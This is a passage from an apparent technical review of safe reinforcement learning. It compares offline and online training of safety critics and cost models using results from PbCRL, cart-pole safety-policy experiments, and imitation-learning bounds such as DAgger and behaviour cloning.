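A critic can be accurate beyond its data if the unfamiliar states resemble familiar ones in the ways that affect safety. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, point out that a robot's dynamics are often the same everywhere. A pole on a cart falls in the same way at either end of a track, so the data have to cover its angles and speeds but not every position. However, the dataset can't be used to test whether the dynamics stay the same in places it doesn't cover. A drone, for example, behaves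 differently close to the ground, which data from flights in open air wouldn't show.

A designer can also keep the policy from moving away from the data. FOCAL does this and met the average cost limit in every benchmark task, but staying close limits how much the policy can improve. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several methods on an example from network control. Methods that stay near the data improve cautiously on the recorded behaviour, while pure imitation can't improve on it. Imitation is safe in this example because a conservative controller produced most of the data, but on the DSRL benchmark, imitating all the data exceeded the cost limit in every task.

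Pessimism makes the critic err toward caution, but it lowers reward and can make later training harder. *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2024) re-evaluates a pessimistic critic more optimistically before online training starts, then aligns it with the offline policy. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains only a policy offline and gives it a new critic after a short warm-up.

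Both methods concern reward critics, whose errors mainly waste time. Starting again with a new safety critic would leave the robot unprotected as it begins to explore. If the robot keeps a pessimistic critic instead, the overcautious estimates can persist, as RLSF's did.

PROCO made FISOR much safer using synthetic violations and no labels from the policy's own runs, so the last premise is too strong. Correcting the critic requires information about the states the policy will reach, but a written rule and a dynamics model can supply some of it. However, someone has to write the rule, and the model may contain errors.

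Offline training also sometimes worked well without online correction. In Recovery RL's block task, freezing the critic after pretraining did much less harm than skipping pretraining, and the KKT half of CF-KKT matched or beat three online methods in one task. So the argument doesn't prove that every offline critic needs online labels. A designer who doesn't use them has to accept less reward, or supply a good rule and a good model.

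### Adding 2,000 online labels

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of offline and online labels. Its method, PbCRL, learns an unwritten constraint. Like Safe RLHF's cost model, it trains on comparisons and safe/unsafe labels, but it learns a cost for every step of a run. A run counts as safe if its true cost is within the limit. The total learned cost of a run, $\hat C(\tau)$, should be above zero for unsafe runs and at most zero for safe ones.

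A network can match all these answers and still get the average cost wrong. Suppose four runs each have a true cost of 10, and a fifth has a cost of 60 because one collision led to several more. The average is 20, which exceeds a limit of 15. If the network scores the four safe runs at −1 and the unsafe run at 2, it matches every label and comparison. But the average score is −0.4, so the policy appears to meet the constraint.

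PbCRL therefore pushes the costs of unsafe runs above a margin $\delta$, called the dead zone. The loss for a single run is

$$-\log\sigma\big(-\hat C(\tau)\big)\ \text{if safe},\qquad -\log\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau)-\delta\big)\ \text{if unsafe}$$

If this raised the unsafe run's score from 2 to 5, the average would be 0.2 and the policy would count as unsafe. Li and colleagues prove that the margin raises the learned costs of unsafe runs, but those costs may still differ from the true ones. In a navigation task called Goal, with a cost limit of 20, the policy's true cost fell from 28.1 with $\delta=0$ to 18.5 with $\delta=1$ and 16.5 with $\delta=2$.

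Another term in the loss encourages the learned costs to vary, because nearly equal costs give the policy little to learn from. Without this term, the policy took longer to become safe in the Goal task and earned about 12% less reward.

Each method had a budget of 20,000 queries. PbCRL used 18,000 of them on recorded runs before training the policy, and 2,000 on the policy's own runs during training. The offline version of PbCRL stopped updating the cost function after the recorded runs. A script with access to the true costs answered all the queries. The table compares the versions in Goal and in Push, where the robot pushes an object past hazards. It also includes a standard preference method, which collects all its labels online.

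| Source of the cost function | Goal: reward | Goal: cost (limit 20) | Push: reward | Push: cost (limit 35) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True costs | 23.5 | 20.7 | 4.8 | 36.2 |
| PbCRL, offline labels only | 24.8 | 22.7 | 3.8 | 37.5 |
| PbCRL, offline and online labels | 23.4 | 18.5 | 3.2 | 34.9 |
| PbCRL with $\delta=0$ in pretraining | 24.6 | 28.1 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| Standard preference method | 24.3 | 27.0 | 4.1 | 41.9 |

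With online labels, the average cost fell by 19% in Goal and 7% in Push, from slightly above the limit to slightly below it in both tasks. Reward also fell, by 6% in Goal and 15% in Push. Only the result for Goal is clear, since the cost difference in Push is smaller than the variation among the five runs of either version. Li and colleagues don't state how many labels the offline version received. If it had only the first 18,000, some of the improvement may come from having more labels.

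The cost model's design mattered more than the source of its labels. Removing the dead zone raised the cost by more than twice as much as removing the online labels. The offline version was also safer than the standard method with all its labels collected online. Even the agent with the true costs slightly exceeded both limits, so wrong labels can't explain all of the offline version's excess.

The test may overstate how well the offline version works, because its recordings came from an agent trained with the true costs. Someone with access to those costs wouldn't need PbCRL, and recordings from a different kind of agent would probably cover the new policy's behaviour less well. The labels were also free of human error. With 10% label noise in Goal, the learned cost distribution was more than twice as far from the true one as it was without noise.

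The full method met the limit in all six robot tasks, while the standard method exceeded it in five. PbCRL also met the limit in two simulated driving tasks. In a small test with the language model Llama-3.2-1B, where another language model judged the answers, PbCRL had a harmlessness win rate of 82.1% against the starting model, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF.

During online training, PbCRL is supposed to adjust $\delta$ until the model predicts the same share of unsafe runs as the labeller reports. The published update uses the gradient of the predicted share, but that share is computed by counting runs with a cost above zero, so its gradient is zero wherever it is defined. An implementation needs another rule, such as raising $\delta$ when the model predicts too few violations.

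Even in the offline version, only the cost function stays fixed, while the policy and the critic that predicts its future costs keep learning in the simulator. The comparison therefore shows what new labels add, but it doesn't test a frozen critic.

### Zero mistakes or more than 25

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues did test frozen critics, under a known, fixed rule. In their main simulated task, a cart has to reach chosen positions on a track while balancing a pole. Leaving the track or letting the pole tilt more than about 23 degrees counts as a mistake. A safety policy and its critics first train for two million steps from a wide variety of starting states. They then stay fixed while a second policy learns to reach the chosen positions.

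Some of the critics predict how many steps the safety policy would need to bring the cart and pole back to a calm state. Others predict how close the system will come to a mistake. Both kinds predict a range of outcomes, and the switch uses the average of the worst 10%. The safety policy takes over if the predicted recovery takes more than 70 steps or if the system is predicted to come too close to a mistake. It returns control once the predicted recovery from the goal policy's proposed action takes 30 steps or fewer.

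The researchers pretrained four safety policies with the same settings but different random seeds, then used each one to protect three goal policies as they trained for 500,000 steps each. One safety policy allowed no mistakes in any of its three runs, while another allowed more than 25. This difference could not have been predicted from the training settings, which were the same for all four.

Every mistake happened while the safety policy was in control, so the switch had come too late. Before a typical failure, the critics disagreed strongly, which suggests they had seen few similar states in pretraining. The goal policy has a different objective from the safety policy, so it took the cart to states that the safety policy had rarely visited. This is the drift away from the data that the argument predicts. The switch's design may also have contributed, because the test for taking over scores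 the safety policy's action instead of the one the goal policy is about to take.

A more cautious threshold, with the safety policy taking over at 30 steps instead of 70, prevented all mistakes without online correction, but the cart reached far fewer goals. Even with the threshold at 70, the cart reached only about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for an unprotected agent. In a second task, a simulated drone made at most 7 mistakes per run and reached almost as many goals as an unprotected one.

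Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two ways to avoid mistakes without such a cautious threshold. The safety policy could keep learning during exploration, or the switch could take the critics' disagreement into account.

These critics learned from their own practice in a simulator, so the study is only indirect evidence about critics trained on recordings. But unlike an offline critic, they could practise from almost any state, see the results of their policy's actions, and then work in the same simulator. So a critic trained on a fixed dataset would probably be at least as unpredictable.

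### Errors that grow with the length of a task

Research on imitation learning offers a theoretical case for online correction. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) consider a policy that makes an error with probability $\epsilon$ at each step in the states the expert visits. The probability that it makes at least one error in $T$ steps is at most $T\epsilon$. The first error may lead to a state unlike any in the recordings, where the policy keeps making errors until the end and incurs a loss of up to 1 per step. The total extra loss can therefore be as high as $T^2\epsilon$.

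Their method, DAgger, lets the learner act and asks the expert what it would have done in each state the learner reached. It adds the answers to the dataset and retrains the policy. If the resulting policy has an error rate of $\epsilon$ in its own states, the extra cost is at most

$$u\,T\,\epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With $T=100$, $\epsilon=0.001$ and $u=2$, the limit is 0.2, compared with 10 for offline imitation. The comparison flatters DAgger a little, since $\epsilon$ may be higher across the more varied states that the learner visits.

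The benefit depends on whether the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. If a car drifts slightly out of its lane, the expert can steer it back, so $u$ is small, but if the car can no longer stop before a barrier, the expert can't prevent a crash. In the worst case, $u$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the online guarantee also grows with $T^2$.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that offline imitation can do better than the older result suggests. Their learner minimises the sum of $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over the expert's recorded actions, a loss that is already common in practice. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the learner's expected shortfall in reward is at most

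$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\omega)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\omega$. Here $n$ is the number of recorded runs, $R$ is the largest possible total reward, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length of the task matters only through $R$ and $|\Pi|$. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R=T$, and the shortfall grows linearly with $T$, as it does for DAgger when recovery is easy.

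The proof uses the probability that the learner and the expert choose different actions at some point in a run. This probability is the same whichever of them is in control, because their runs match until they first choose different actions. Errors in states that only the learner reaches therefore can't increase this probability.

Foster and colleagues also prove that no online method can improve on this linear growth for every set of policies. But their result requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly and that $|\Pi|$ does not grow with the length of the task, as when the learner uses one network for every step. If the learner can only approximate the expert, its error at each step can again add up over the run.

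Online interaction can also help for reasons unrelated to task length. In one constructed example, a state that the expert never visits would reveal which policy the expert follows. An online learner can visit that state deliberately, but an offline learner cannot get that information. A learner whose expert never breaks the constraint has a similar problem.

Robots usually have continuous actions, for which the worst case is more severe. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the errors of many imitation methods can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even with longer demonstrations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes settings like that of Foster and colleagues as ill-suited to continuous control, because they require an unrealistically close match to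 the expert's policy. One remedy it studies is changing how the data are collected. Still, when Foster and colleagues tested a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, the robot's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task.

These limits change for safety if a run ends at its first violation, because its total cost is then at most 1. An offline imitator can do worse than the expert only after a first error, so its probability of a violation is at most $T\epsilon$ higher than the expert's, and the limit no longer grows quadratically with $T$. With online correction, the limit is $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is now the most that one wrong action can raise the probability of a violation. Correction therefore helps most when errors are recoverable. If a single error makes a violation certain, then $u=1$ and the two limits are the same.

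The formula from Foster and colleagues also applies to violations if a run without violations gets a reward of 1 and any other run gets 0. With a million candidate policies and $\omega=0.05$, about 14,000 recorded runs would keep the learner's violation rate within one percentage point of the expert's.

All of this assumes that the policy copies the expert, but a task policy behind a safety filter is trained to earn reward and goes wherever the filter allows. A low error rate on the recordings therefore doesn't guarantee a low error rate in use. Foster and colleagues' result supports keeping a policy close to expert data, but it doesn't show that an offline critic can supervise a policy that moves away from that data. DAgger's procedure, in which an expert labels the states the learner visits, is easier to transfer than its guarantee. HIRL's Blocker, for example, learned from a person's decisions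 about actions the agent proposed.

### Choosing between offline and online training

A system that has stopped learning is easier to check before deployment. If 299 independent test runs produce no violations, the tester can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 1%, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. This result applies only while the critic, the policy and the environment stay the same. Freezing only the critic isn't enough, because a policy that is still learning can reach states where the critic is wrong, as the cart experiments show.

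Combining offline and online training doesn't avoid this problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training offline first, then deploying the policy with a safety layer or limited authority and fine-tuning it under strict monitoring. It warns that this is "not a loophole around safety", because the system has to meet online safety requirements as soon as it collects new data. In FARL, Li and colleagues keep the safety model fixed during fine-tuning, which makes it easier to inspect but leaves its mistakes uncorrected.

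| | Offline only | Online only | Offline, then online |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violations during learning | None by the learner, but someone may have to stage or record them | The agent commits its own unless a person or a model prevents them | Often fewer than with online training alone, but still possible wherever the critic is wrong |
| Expert labour | Before training: a rule, labels or demonstrations | Throughout training, sometimes at the agent's pace | Mostly before training; PbCRL used 18,000 queries offline and 2,000 online |
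| Changed rule | Relabel the data and retrain, which is quick with a written rule and slow by hand | New feedback teaches the new rule, possibly after violations | Relabel the old data, then collect feedback on new behaviour |
| Changed environment | The critic may stay wrong until someone records new data | The critic can adapt, but may need new violations to do so | The critic can adapt from a better starting point, as in MESA |
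| Checking before deployment | Possible, and valid while the policy and environment stay the same | Possible for one version, but each update needs a new check | Possible for the offline version, but each online update needs a new check |
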